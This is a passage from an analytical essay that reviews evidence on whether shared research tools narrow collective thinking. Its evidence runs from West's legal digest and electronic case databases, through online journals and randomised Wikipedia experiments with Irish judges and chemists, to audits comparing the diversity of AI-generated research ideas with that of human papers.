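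Custer also sees a contradiction in Dabney's argument. If the headings include every idea found in the cases, no idea in the cases can become unthinkable because it lacks a heading. The two claims are consistent only if the headings lag behind the cases. A new argument has to appear in some opinions before the editors give it a key number, and until then they file it under old ones. In that case, the digest would have slowed new arguments without excluding them, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than Berring's.

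### What electronic search was supposed to change

The databases Lexis and Westlaw hold the full text of opinions, so a lawyer can find a case by searching for any word in it. In the early systems, lawyers typed Boolean queries, which combine words with connectors such as "and" and return only the documents that match. None of the seven steps in Kuh's outline of an electronic search requires a key number.

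Kuh identified three differences that could matter. Lawyers who search electronically rely less on key numbers to identify relevant theories and cases. When they open a case, they are less likely to see it through an editor's description. They also come across more opinions, and different ones. Kuh then turned to psychological research on how labels and categories influence people's judgment and how people favour information that fits what they already believe.

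Kuh made two predictions from this. The first, *diversity in framing*, was that lawyers would differ more in the legal theories they applied to a set of facts, because they no longer relied on a common list of headings. The second, *tilting at windmills*, was that lawyers would bring more marginal cases and make more marginal arguments. Someone who searches for the vocabulary of a weak theory will probably find an opinion somewhere that uses it. Kuh thought that judges might gain power, because they would have more theories to choose from, and that the profession might have to revise its penalties for hopeless arguments.

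So Kuh expected lawyers as a group to consider a wider range of ideas once the shared classification lost its influence. Berring expected much the same and called the result "information anarchy". Both forecasts depend on the assumption that the digest had been limiting that range. If the forecasts were wrong, that would be evidence against the assumption too, but not decisive evidence, since something else about electronic search might make lawyers' ideas converge again.

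Berring explained why electronic search might change legal research slowly at first. Westlaw included its headnotes and key numbers in the database, and judges kept writing in the old vocabulary, so lawyers who wanted good results still had to think in the old categories. He expected the real break to come with students who had grown up with internet search engines. He may be right, but this explanation makes his theory hard to test, because a defender can always say that a study finding no change was done too early.

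Electronic databases undoubtedly led to a large increase in the number of cases lawyers could cite. In the 1960s and 1970s, federal appeals courts began to leave many of their opinions unpublished, partly to save shelf space and research costs, and often barred lawyers from citing them. The databases made these opinions as easy to find as any others. Lawyers cited them anyway, sometimes in breach of the rules, and a new federal rule allowed it in 2006. Kuh found many references to online access in the hearings on that rule. Even with more cases available, lawyers may still all choose the same few.

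Kuh also mentions *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, the 2008 case in which the Supreme Court struck down laws that allowed the death penalty for raping a child. Neither the parties nor the Court had noticed that military law had recently authorised the same penalty. A blogger who wrote about military justice pointed it out after the decision. Kuh suspects that researchers had come to depend on a database called "All Federal Cases", which left out military cases. If so, they shared a blind spot of the kind that people now fear from AI. The explanation is weak, though, because everyone missed a federal statute and an executive order, and a search of cases is a poor way to find either. The Court later added a footnote saying that the omission had not affected its reasoning.

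### What courts and scholars went on to cite

If electronic search changed legal thinking, judges' citations should show some trace of it. Hellyer (2005), in *Assessing the Influence of Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, tested commentators' predictions against 180 opinions of the California Supreme Court. The commentators had predicted that courts would cite more cases, more recent cases, more cases from other states, and more electronic and secondary sources. According to Kuh's summary of the results, electronic research had produced none of these changes.

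Michael Whiteman reached a similar conclusion about the Supreme Courts of California and the United States. According to an abstract reprinted in Cal Blog of Appeal's *Does Internet technology influence the way lawyers and judges think?*, Whiteman compared citations from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and found that citation practices in the internet age closely resembled earlier ones. Whiteman adds that such worries go back to at least 1821, when Justice Joseph Story complained that young lawyers relied on treatises and didn't read the cases.

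People who quote Hellyer's result tend to overlook that it concerns how much the court cited and what kinds of sources it used, which is closer to individual breadth than to collective range. A court's averages can stay flat while the range of cases it uses shrinks or grows.

Other comparisons did find differences. Elizabeth McKenzie and Susan Vaughn sampled briefs from Massachusetts cases that raised new legal questions. They found reasoning by analogy in 56% of the sampled briefs from 1956 to 1965 and 48% of those from 1993 to 2003. Berring compared US Supreme Court opinions from 1899 with some from 1999 and found the later ones longer, more convoluted and more likely to cite sources other than cases and statutes. *The Use of Legal Scholarship by the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Schwartz and Petherbridge, 2011) reports a marked increase in citations of legal scholarship over 59 years.

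Electronic search may have contributed to any of these, but far too much else changed over the same decades for a comparison of two dates to isolate its effect. *The vanishing common law judge?*, an article on how trial judges use precedent, lists several causes for a shift in judging, including online research, heavier reliance on law clerks, the growth of government and a Supreme Court that prefers a more hierarchical judiciary. Comparing two dates works a little better in Hellyer's case, where the predicted changes did not appear at all, although even there two opposite influences might have cancelled out.

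Among citation counts, the most direct evidence of narrowing comes from Casey Fronk's 2010 study of federal appeals courts. Judges often support a point with a *string citation*, a list of several cases. According to Krieger and Kuh's *Accessing Law* (2014), Fronk concluded that electronic research had caused a statistically significant fall in the number of different cases cited in these lists. One would expect the opposite if electronic research had led lawyers and judges to more varied cases. But a string citation largely serves to show support for a point the judge has already settled. Judges may have considered as many cases as before but listed fewer because any reader with a database can find the others in seconds.

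In a study published in 2011, Sara Lowe and Karen Wallace examined whether scholars cited older law journal articles more often after the database HeinOnline put their full text online. They found no increase. The study covered academic articles and not court decisions, but it suggests that inconvenience was not what had kept people from citing old work.

The range of precedent a court draws on may affect how influential its decision becomes. *Common Law Evolution and Judicial Impact in the Age of Information* (Whalen, Uzzi and Mukherjee, 2017) analysed opinions of the Supreme Courts of the United States, Canada and India. About a fifth of the opinions cited mostly recent cases but also some much older ones, and these were more than twice as likely as the rest to become highly influential. This doesn't show that the mixture made them influential, since judges may research more thoroughly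 when they know a case is important. Still, a tool that made old cases harder to find could do more harm than a count of citations would suggest.

### Experiments with law students

Court records can't show what the same person would have found with a different tool. In an experiment published in 2005, Lee Peoples had 28 students of advanced legal research answer questions using print digests, ordinary electronic word searches and KeySearch, Westlaw's electronic search by key number. They used the tools in varying orders. Half the questions asked for a rule, such as whether a state can ban car number plates with symbols that some people find offensive. The other half asked for a case with similar facts, such as one about a guest whose rare coins disappear from a hotel safe. The answer to each question was a single federal district court decision.

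Students in Peoples's experiment did slightly better on rule questions with electronic sources and on fact questions with print, although critics had warned that electronic search would make abstract principles harder to find. The students had much clearer opinions of the tools, ranking word searches as the most effective method and the digest at or near the bottom. They also felt confident sooner when they searched electronically but got more answers right overall in print, so their impressions were a poor guide even to their own accuracy. Because every question had a single right answer, the experiment couldn't show whether either tool led the group to a wider set of cases.

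Krieger and Kuh designed a more open task. They gave 20 second- and third-year students at Hofstra University the same hypothetical legal problem. Ten used only printed sources in the library, and ten used only electronic sources at a computer. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions and coded what each student did. The two groups differed in how they framed the problem, which sources they went to, how they handled those sources and which legal concepts they mentioned in their conclusions.

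This is the best direct evidence that the medium affects research, but it is limited. Each group had only ten people, so one or two unusual students could change the result, and the researchers did not control for differences in background. Most of the students were also inexperienced at research with books. One of those in the library said, "I wish I was a better book researcher." Their difficulties may reflect what law schools had stopped teaching more than how a practised lawyer of 1957 would have used a digest.

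The experiment also left Kuh's main prediction untested. Collective range depends on how much the members of each group differed from one another, and a difference between the print and electronic groups doesn't show that. If all ten electronic students had settled on one theory and all ten print students on another, the groups would have looked very different, but the range within each would have been narrow. Krieger and Kuh say that money and logistics kept them from testing the prediction directly.

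### One search in six databases

In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart tested whether electronic search systems differ from one another, which neither experiment did. Mart ran the same searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, and compared the top ten results. Because each search was limited to one jurisdiction, Mart could be fairly sure that all six systems were searching much the same cases.

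The databases' results hardly overlapped. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and only about 7% appeared in all six. Mart puts this down to choices made by the engineers, such as whether a search for five words can return a case that contains only four of them, how close together the words must be, and which synonyms the system adds without telling the user. Lawyers can't see these choices, because the companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets. When an Amazon technician mislabelled a set of books as "adult" in 2009, 57,000 titles dropped out of the site's results and their authors noticed, but a lawyer has no comparable way of finding out that the best case was ranked fortieth.

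How this affects narrowing depends on how many of the databases lawyers use, just as it does with language models. If nearly all lawyers use Westlaw, a lawyer and her opponent who type the same words will get the same ten cases, even if the other five databases would return different ones. Mart's figures describe what lawyers could find by searching several databases, but don't show that any lawyers do this.

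Some of the variety also comes from irrelevant results. Mart judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant and 57% of Lexis's, but only about 40% for each of the four newer services. A case that appears in only one list may be a relevant one that the other five services missed, or it may be irrelevant. The important figure is the overlap among relevant cases, which could be a good deal higher than the overall overlap.

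### When courts and lawyers find the same cases

*Citation Stickiness* (Bennardo and Chew, 2019) tests the thinkable-thoughts claim more directly than anything discussed so far. In an appeal, each side submits a brief that cites the cases it considers important, and the court then writes an opinion that cites cases of its own choosing. Bennardo and Chew call a citation "sticky" if it appears in both the opinion and at least one party's brief. An opinion's citation stickiness is the share of its cited cases that were already in the briefs. If an opinion cites ten cases and the briefs cited six of them, its stickiness is 60%.

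Bennardo and Chew traced 7,552 cases that courts cited in 325 federal appeals and found that 49% were "sticky", meaning they had also appeared in a party's brief. Judges or their staff had found the rest themselves. The sticky share varied widely between appeals. In one, 31 of the 33 cases the court cited appeared in no brief, while in another all 11 came from the parties.

Those appeals dated from 2017, so on their own they provide no evidence about the digest's effect. *Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts* (Kirschenfeld and Chew, 2021) then applied the same measure to samples of cases from 1957, 1987 and 2017 in one federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. Lawyers all worked in print in 1957, were partway through the move to databases by 1987, and had completed it by 2017.

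Kirschenfeld and Chew found that courts and parties agreed significantly less about which cases were relevant in 1957 than in either of the later years. The thinkable-thoughts claim implies the opposite. If one classification controlled legal thought, the lawyers on both sides and the court should have looked under the same key numbers, read the same headnotes and arrived at many of the same cases. Agreement should then have been high in 1957 and fallen as lawyers relied less on the digest. Hannon and Robbins (2022) call the result surprising in *Preface to Legal Communication & Rhetoric*, the introduction to the journal volume that published the study, because earlier scholarship had predicted the reverse.

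This seriously weakens the idea that key numbers unified the law. A defender could reply that the digest taught judges and lawyers to classify problems the same way, even when they cited different cases. Two lawyers who both treat the mangy dog as a question of warranty think alike even if one cites an Ohio case and the other a Texas one, and stickiness wouldn't measure that similarity. But Berring's account depends on how people found cases. If people who shared the digest didn't find the same ones, the claim needs other evidence, which its defenders haven't produced.

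Sharing a research tool may still affect agreement, because the same result fits quite well with the theory that *electronic* search increased it. If lawyers and law clerks type similar words into the same two databases and read the first results, they will find the same cases more often than people who leaf through digests, follow different leads and stop at different points. On that reading, stickiness rose because research became more uniform, and Kuh's prediction of growing divergence was wrong. The shrinking string citations that Fronk reported would also fit. But agreement was already higher in 1987, when lawyers still relied on Boolean queries and many also used books, so modern ranked results can't explain the first part of the rise.

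Another explanation may be a change in how law clerks, the young lawyers who help judges with research and drafting, used the briefs. The sociologist Thomas Marvell interviewed court staff in the 1970s, and several clerks said they hardly used the briefs or used them only as a starting point. If clerks later relied more on the briefs, perhaps because the court had more appeals to get through, stickiness would rise even if there were no change in what anyone could find. More clerks with more time would lower it. A sticky citation is evidence that two searches found the same case only if the clerk found it separately, and the citation doesn't show whether the clerk did so or copied it from the brief.

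Stickiness also depends on how many cases the briefs cite. Suppose a hundred cases are equally relevant to an appeal and the court picks ten of them at random. If the briefs cite 20 of the hundred, about two of the court's ten will be in the briefs, for a stickiness of 20%. If the briefs cite 40, stickiness doubles to 40%, although the court and the parties still agree no more than chance would produce. In the 2017 appeals, the briefs cited about 72 cases per appeal and the opinions about 23. If lawyers in 1957 cited far fewer, that alone could explain some or all of the rise.

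The Fourth Circuit may also be an unusual choice of court. *Briefs, Opinions, and Citations in Federal Appeals*, a study of appeals filed in 2002, found briefs written by lawyers in only 22% of the circuit's cases, the lowest share of any federal circuit, compared with 54% in the Eighth. The Fourth Circuit appeals with such briefs are therefore a select group, and they may have been selected differently in 1957.

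Marvell's own figures give reason for caution about the whole trend. In 112 cases that a northern state's supreme court heard in the year to June 1972, a little less than half the authorities in the opinions had come up in the parties' briefs or oral arguments. In 30 civil cases from the federal Sixth Circuit, the share was 55%. Both numbers are close to the 2017 figure of 49%, even though lawyers were still working almost entirely in print. The comparison is rough because Marvell counted all legal authorities, not just cases. Still, it suggests either that agreement in the print era varied a lot from court to court or that the Fourth Circuit of 1957 was an unusual starting point.

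Even a perfect measurement of stickiness wouldn't show whether the collective range of cases had narrowed, because stickiness measures agreement within a dispute rather than variety across disputes. If the briefs and the opinion in each of ten appeals on the same legal issue cited the same five cases, stickiness would be 100%. But the courts would have relied on only five cases in total if all ten appeals used the same five, and on fifty if each appeal used a different five. A rise in stickiness could also reflect justified agreement, if better tools helped both sides and the court find the decision that controls the outcome.

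### How far the history carries over to AI

Search tools have changed how American lawyers look for cases and which cases they see. Some studies found a small effect on which cases briefs and opinions cite, others found contradictory effects, and the effect is unproven overall. None of this research randomly assigned different search tools to working judges or lawyers and then tracked what they cited, although a later experiment with Wikipedia articles came closer for judges. The history therefore can't support a confident claim that a shared AI system will make lawyers think alike. It isn't reassuring either, because hardly anyone measured the variety of cases or theories across the profession.

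Citations may have held fairly steady because of the way courts work. Precedent obliges lawyers and judges to cite certain decisions, whichever research tool they use. Lawyers also have a strong incentive to find cases their opponents left out, and the judge's clerk may repeat the research, so there is a fair chance that someone who searched differently will catch a mistake or omission. Reviewers and rivals check scientists' work too, but scientists seldom face an opponent who is paid to find what they missed.

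Marcotte, a law librarian, describes AI-assisted research as a third phase after books and databases. Digests and databases supply cases, from which lawyers must work out an argument, whereas an AI assistant also suggests the argument and drafts the page. The legal magazine Slaw has reported the worry that judges who start from machine-written text will converge on its arguments and so narrow the common law. In 1957 the lawyers on both sides and the court had the same digest and still cited noticeably different cases. Much of that variety must have come from what they did after consulting the digest, which is work an AI assistant can now do for them.

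## What online journals and Wikipedia did to citations

Scientists moved from print to electronic research at about the same time as lawyers, and they left a much larger record of the change. Citation indexes list the references in millions of papers published before, during and after the move. Researchers who have studied these records disagree about whether citations became more concentrated. Other researchers later ran experiments in which they randomly chose which court decisions and chemistry topics got a Wikipedia article. These experiments give firmer evidence of how a convenient summary affects experts' work.

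### Fewer papers, and newer ones

The case that online journals narrowed science rests largely on *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008). Evans, a sociologist who later studied scientists' use of AI, linked citation records from 1945 to 2005 with a directory of which journals were online and how far back their online issues went. The data covered 34 million articles. Publishers put back issues online at different times, so Evans could compare each journal and subfield with itself as more of its issues went online. The models also adjusted for the year and for the citing articles' length and number of references.

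References became more recent as journals went online. Their average age was 5.6 years, and it fell by about a month for each additional year of issues available online. One more year of free online issues was associated with a 14% drop in the number of distinct articles cited. For a typical journal that gained five more years of online issues, both free and by subscription, the model predicts a drop from 600 distinct articles cited to 200.

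Evans also measured how concentrated citations were within each journal by summing the squares of each article's share of citations. Ten more years of subscription access would raise this sum from 0.088 to 0.105, lowering the effective number of cited articles from about 11 to 9.5. Free access slightly reduced concentration within journals, but it concentrated citations on a subfield's leading journals.

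The larger figures are projections. The average availability in the data was only 1.85 years, so a forecast for ten more years extends the pattern far beyond that average. The number of distinct articles that scientists cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005 because science was growing. Evans claims it would have risen faster if the journals had stayed print-only.

Evans's explanation is that people search online but browse in print. Someone leafing through a bound volume passes older and only loosely related articles on the way to the one she wants, and she cites some of them. An online search skips those articles, and hyperlinks then take her to work that others already cite. Her own citation makes that work a little more prominent for the next reader. Evans expected scientists to reach consensus faster, and to forget findings sooner if they didn't quickly become part of it. The effect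 was strongest in the life sciences and less noticeable in business and legal scholarship, according to *Research Publications Online* (2008), a news release from the US National Science Foundation.

### What the critics said

Some critics accepted the pattern but doubted that it was harmful. Stevan Harnad, a campaigner for free access to research, argued in a comment on Evans's paper that scientists used to cite what their libraries could afford, which wasn't always the best work, and could be more selective once everything was accessible. Phil Davis, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), attributed the change to online tools such as rankings by relevance or number of citations, and suggested that science might be working more efficiently. Evans didn't measure the quality of the articles that were no longer cited, so the data can't show whether scientists were following one another or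 choosing better work.

Another objection, from the biologist von Bartheld and two colleagues, is that citation databases don't record why an author cites a paper, which may be to refute it. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Professor challenges ‘Science’ on citation article*, von Bartheld thought Evans had jumped to the conclusion that people who cite fewer papers follow prevailing opinion.

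The most serious challenge came from Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received in the years after publication. Citations had become more widely spread. In the early 1970s, about half of new papers were cited within two years. By 2005 the figure was 80% in medicine, 60% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55% in the social sciences. Between 1990 and 2005, the share of papers needed to account for 80% of citations rose from 24% to 33% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. The sum of squares that Evans had used to measure concentration also fell. Only the humanities showed no trend, perhaps because humanities scholars mostly cite books.

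Larivière and colleagues called their evidence practically irrefutable, and it was strong evidence of the overall trend. But they conceded that they hadn't looked at which journals were online. Most journals were online by then and citations were still spreading out, so they inferred that Evans's effect must be either marginal or an artefact. That doesn't follow, because online access could have narrowed citations while the growth of science broadened them by more.

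Evans's result is open to doubt for a different reason. The model of citation age allowed for a steady trend over the years, but journals moved online rapidly from the late 1990s. If citation habits began changing faster or slower around then for some other reason, that change could appear in the model as an effect of online access. In a letter to *Science*, *Literature Citations in the Internet Era* (2009), Larivière and colleagues also objected that measuring the age of references requires looking at all of them, whereas Evans's main analysis counted only citations to work from the previous 20 years.

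### How similar data give opposite answers

Whether citations appear to become more or less equal can depend on whether uncited papers are counted. Suppose a field publishes ten papers, of which five get four citations each and five get none. Some years later it publishes another ten, and the only difference is that the bottom five now get one citation each. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0, when all papers have the same number of citations, to nearly 1, when one paper has them all. If an analyst counts all ten papers in each group, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the analyst leaves out uncited papers, it rises from 0 to 0.3, because the five papers left in the first group have four citations each, while the second group includes papers with four and papers with one.

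Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found the same reversal in real data. They used papers from 1980 to 2020 in journals that Web of Science covered throughout that period. They counted both the citations that each year's papers later received and the citations those papers made to earlier work. For each count, they measured how the Gini coefficient changed over the whole period, with and without uncited papers.

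| | Uncited papers included | Uncited papers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Counting forwards | Fell by 5–8% | Fell by 0–2.5% |
| Counting backwards | Fell by 5–8% | Rose by 4–7% |

Evans counted backwards from references, which leaves out uncited papers unless someone adds them. This helps explain the disagreement, but not fully, because Larivière and colleagues reported that their sum-of-squares measure also fell when they counted backwards. That measure falls almost automatically as a field grows, even if citing habits stay the same.

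The findings also depend on the period studied and on whether a study counts citations by paper or by author. Kozlowski and colleagues found that citation concentration fell from about 1990 until somewhere between 2005 and 2010, and stagnated or rose before and after. A study that stops in 2005 therefore gives a more reassuring picture than one that starts in 2010. Kozlowski and colleagues also cite work by Nielsen and Andersen in which the most-cited authors took a growing share of all citations, even though citations to papers became more dispersed.

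They prefer the forward count with uncited papers included. This seems the better choice for a study of collective range, since a paper that goes from no citations to one has at least entered the discussion. But the extra citations may be weak evidence of how widely people search. If scientists cited at random among 100 papers, about 61 would remain uncited after 50 citations, but only about 13 after 200. Reference lists have grown longer and more papers are being published, so the share of uncited papers would have fallen even if scientists searched no more widely. In *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) used simulations to show that changes in such totals bias the Gini coefficient, the sum of squares and the share of papers ever cited towards lower inequality. They concluded that most of the apparent recent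 decline in inequality in each field they examined was an artefact.

Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of the fall in uncited papers to the growing output of Europe and Asia, whose scientists supply many of the citations to papers cited only once. So a field can cite a wider range of work because new people have joined it, even if its existing members cite as narrowly as before.

The top of the distribution gives a steadier comparison because uncited papers don't affect it. Over the four decades, the most-cited 1% of papers kept about 10% of all citations, while the top 10%'s share of citations received within two years of publication fell from 50% to 44%. Scientists therefore did not come to rely on fewer papers overall. It remains unknown whether they would have cited even more widely without online search.

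### Google Scholar and older papers

Evans's finding about age has held up less well. In *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), the Google Scholar team (Verstak and colleagues) found that the share of citations going to papers at least ten years older than the citing paper grew substantially between 1990 and 2013. The shares going to papers at least 15 and at least 20 years older also grew substantially. Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues confirmed the trend in *Reviving the past* (2015), using different data and measures.

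Google's team explained that old papers had become about as easy to find as new ones, so important work no longer got lost on library shelves. *Back to the past* (2016) suggests a less favourable explanation. Google Scholar favours highly cited documents, and most people look only at the first page of results. Old papers have had longer to collect citations, so they appear on that page, get cited again and stay there. The paper presents this only as a hypothesis and as part of the cause.

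If the hypothesis is right, Evans may have identified the right mechanism but was wrong about the direction of its effect. The news release on Evans's study described search tools that sorted results by date and relevance, which would favour recent papers from prominent journals. A tool that sorts by citations favours old, famous papers. Readers could follow both rankings equally closely, yet the average age of their references would fall with the first and rise with the second. An increase in citations to old papers is therefore poor evidence of a wider range, because scientists could be rediscovering thousands of forgotten papers or all citing the same fifty classics.

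### Irish judges and Wikipedia

In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) controlled which cases had a convenient summary, whereas none of the studies above could control who used which tool. Law students and staff at Maynooth University wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. Before that, Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. The researchers paired decisions from the same year and area of law that courts had cited about equally often, then randomly picked one from each pair. They uploaded the articles on those 77 decisions in 2019 and 2020 and kept the other 77 articles private.

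By the end of 2020, each case with a public article was getting about 0.12 more citations a month than the comparison cases, an increase of 23% on the earlier average. That result was only marginally statistically significant. But in the High Court, which hears serious cases first, the increase was 0.129 citations a month, or 66%, and was highly significant. There was no detectable effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court.

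The High Court increase amounts to about one extra citation per case every eight months. High Court citations fell overall after the uploads because of the pandemic and court holidays, so the percentage increase mainly reflects how the summarised cases did relative to a shrinking comparison group. Under a different statistical model, their advantage is roughly double. The result didn't depend on any one pair of cases, and cases whose articles had more page views tended to get more citations.

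Thompson and colleagues think the High Court relied on Wikipedia because it was busier than the two appeal courts. It had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the appeal courts. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary workload, and the High Court differs in other ways, such as having to establish the facts.

The articles also appear to have affected the wording of judgments. The researchers had written articles on all 154 cases, so they could check whether later judgments resembled the published articles more than the unpublished ones. They compared word frequencies, giving more weight to rare words, and found a small increase in similarity. The increase persisted when they removed quotations from the articles, which suggests that judgments picked up some of the Wikipedia authors' own phrasing. This evidence is weaker than the evidence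 for citations, and some versions of the test fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

It is unclear whether judges, their staff or lawyers were reading Wikipedia. The extra citations included cases that supported the judge's conclusion but hardly any that the judge distinguished, or set aside as not applicable. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their staff used the articles while writing, since lawyers on both sides would presumably have added cases of both kinds. They couldn't check directly because they had no access to the lawyers' filings. About five in six of the extra High Court citations were neutral descriptions of the legal background. Wikipedia may therefore have changed which cases a judgment mentioned far more than the reasons for its outcome.

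### The chemistry experiment

In an earlier, similar experiment on science, reported in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded a random half of the articles, each of which drew more than 4,400 views a month. They compared the wording of all 43 with that of papers published in 50 chemistry journals before the upload and three to nine months after it.

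The wording of chemistry papers became less similar to the unpublished articles, as expected when a field moves on to other subjects, but slightly more similar to the published ones. On average, a Wikipedia article raised similarity by 0.033 percentage points from a base of 1.48, or about 2%. The shift was concentrated in papers on closely related subjects, and Thompson and Hanley roughly estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. The effect was largest in introductions and about half as large in methods sections, where it was only weakly significant. So the articles seem to have affected how chemists described their field more than how they ran experiments, although nine months may be too short to see a change in methods.

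The experiment also randomised the references listed in the articles. In models designed for counts, papers listed in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than those listed in the unpublished ones. A standard regression on the logarithm of citations showed no significant difference, and with only 107 papers in the comparison, the 91% estimate could easily be wrong. A second round with 45 econometrics articles attracted less than a thirtieth of the first round's views and was too small to support any conclusion.

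A trial of free access helps isolate the effect of the summaries. The Wilson Quarterly describes a study in which Davis and colleagues made some journal articles free to read. People read those articles much more, but cited them no more than articles behind a subscription. This fits Davis's view that signals about what deserves attention matter more than access, and a Wikipedia article provides both such a signal and an explanation. The study doesn't directly test Evans's claim, though, because both groups of articles were already online.

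### Which items get a summary

The two Wikipedia experiments are good evidence that a convenient summary can change what experts cite and, to a lesser degree, how they write. The effect appeared even among judges, whose profession discourages relying on Wikipedia for the law. An AI assistant is at least as convenient, so it very likely has some influence of this kind too. Thompson and colleagues note that commercial legal databases already use language models to summarise judgments.

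Whether this influence narrows the range depends on which items get summaries. Suppose judges cite 154 cases, and half of them get 66% more citations than the other half. The effective number of cases, calculated from the sum of squares as for Evans's figures, is then about 145. If summaries raise the citations of the leading half by another 66%, it falls to about 126. If the summaries go to the other half instead, with the same effect, those cases catch up and the effective number rises to 154.

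Outside an experiment, well-known material gets written up first. When Thompson and Hanley's students checked chemistry textbooks and course outlines against Wikipedia, they found 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47% of the master's-level ones. An AI assistant removes that bottleneck because it can summarise an obscure paper as easily as a famous one, but the user has to know that the paper exists to ask for it. When she asks an open question, the assistant selects what to mention, and one that favours much-cited work could repeat the cycle that *Back to the past* describes.

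The experiments also don't show whether the extra citations replaced others. A judgment has no fixed number of citations, so judges may have added the cases summarised on Wikipedia to their usual ones, or cited them in place of cases outside the experiment. Thompson and colleagues raise the possibility that judges overlook precedents without a Wikipedia article, but neither experiment measured how many distinct cases or papers the whole profession cited before and after.

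Every judge who opened the Wikipedia article on a case read practically the same text, since editors made only minor changes during the experiment. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each user, so how much it leads users towards a common view, and towards the same wording and framing, depends on how much those answers differ.

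## Whether AI systems propose a narrower range of ideas than people do

An AI assistant can give a hundred chemists differently worded answers that all contain the same idea. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens by comparing large amounts of AI output with human work, mostly without having people use the AI. These audits go out of date quickly. Most of them tested models released between 2024 and mid-2026, and several relied on small or inexpensive ones.

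An early result that people still quote comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. A program then discarded every idea whose embedding was too close to that of an earlier one, leaving about 200 per topic, or 5%.

This is weaker evidence of narrowness than it looks, because larger samples have higher duplicate rates and nobody has asked 4,000 people for ideas on one of these topics for comparison. It does suggest that a single model starts to run out of new ideas on a topic after a few hundred. One researcher would never notice, but a large field that kept asking the same model the same question might.

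*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) looked for duplicates in a much smaller group. Claude Haiku proposed one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, eight from each of three specialities, and four received a direction that repeated somebody else's. Eight specialists in one area might overlap that much without AI help, so the count means little without a human comparison.

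### An audit of 219,655 ideas

The largest comparison of AI ideas with human papers is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, May 2026). Tang and Yang grouped papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas based on how similar their reference lists were. From these areas they drew sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. They gave an AI system the titles and abstracts in each set and asked it for a new research idea, consisting of a question and a method.

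Tang and Yang used five frameworks, which are ways of organising a model's work. In the simplest, the model answers once. In AI Scientist, it criticises and revises its own idea over five rounds, and in ResearchAgent it develops the problem, the method and the experiments in separate stages. Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a postdoc and a doctoral student. Co-Scientist generates rival hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. Tang and Yang ran these frameworks with GPT-5.4 and four open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Hermes 4 and a version of Qwen. All the prompts included a request for novelty, which in Agent Laboratory was a demand for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

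Tang and Yang measured breadth as the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings of ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for an equal number of human papers, a difference of 7.5%. Ideas from every framework and every model were less varied than the human papers, and mathematics was the only field without a gap. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap of the five models, at 0.518 against 0.585, so a more capable model didn't produce more varied ideas. The mean distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about a third of the overall gap.

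The AI ideas also stayed close to their starting papers. Their average distance from the centre of the five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Agent Laboratory came closest to the human average, at 0.382, and the single-answer method, which could not search the literature, had the lowest average, at 0.265. Most of the AI ideas (90.4%) proposed a method that did not appear in the starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new research question.

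Two other results are less direct evidence about range. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research keywords, while the later human papers covered 36.5%. But a group that avoided fashionable topics would also score badly on that test. Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, and the AI ideas scored about a fifth lower than the later human papers. In a check on real papers, these estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

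### Are published papers a fair comparison?

A published paper has been through its authors' doubts, a search for funding, months of work and peer review, while Tang and Yang's AI ideas were raw. It's hard to tell whether this difference makes the human ideas look more or less varied. Reviewers may reject the strangest human ideas, which would make the published record narrower than what people considered. But scientists also drop an idea when they find that somebody else has published it, which removes duplicates that a set of raw human ideas would still contain.

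Tang and Yang's comparison with human papers is not entirely fair. They made 232,800 runs from 11,520 sets of papers, so about 20 runs answered each request, whereas the human papers came from teams with different data, equipment and reading. The comparison of distances is even less fair. An AI system had to build on all five papers together, which pulls an idea towards their centre, whereas a later human paper qualified by citing any one of them, perhaps only for a technique. Some of the gap between 0.322 and 0.410 would probably appear even if the AI systems' ideas were as adventurous as the scientists'. The gap in breadth is harder to attribute to the design, but it is small, and mean pairwise distance performed poorly when Su and colleagues tested it as a measure of diversity.

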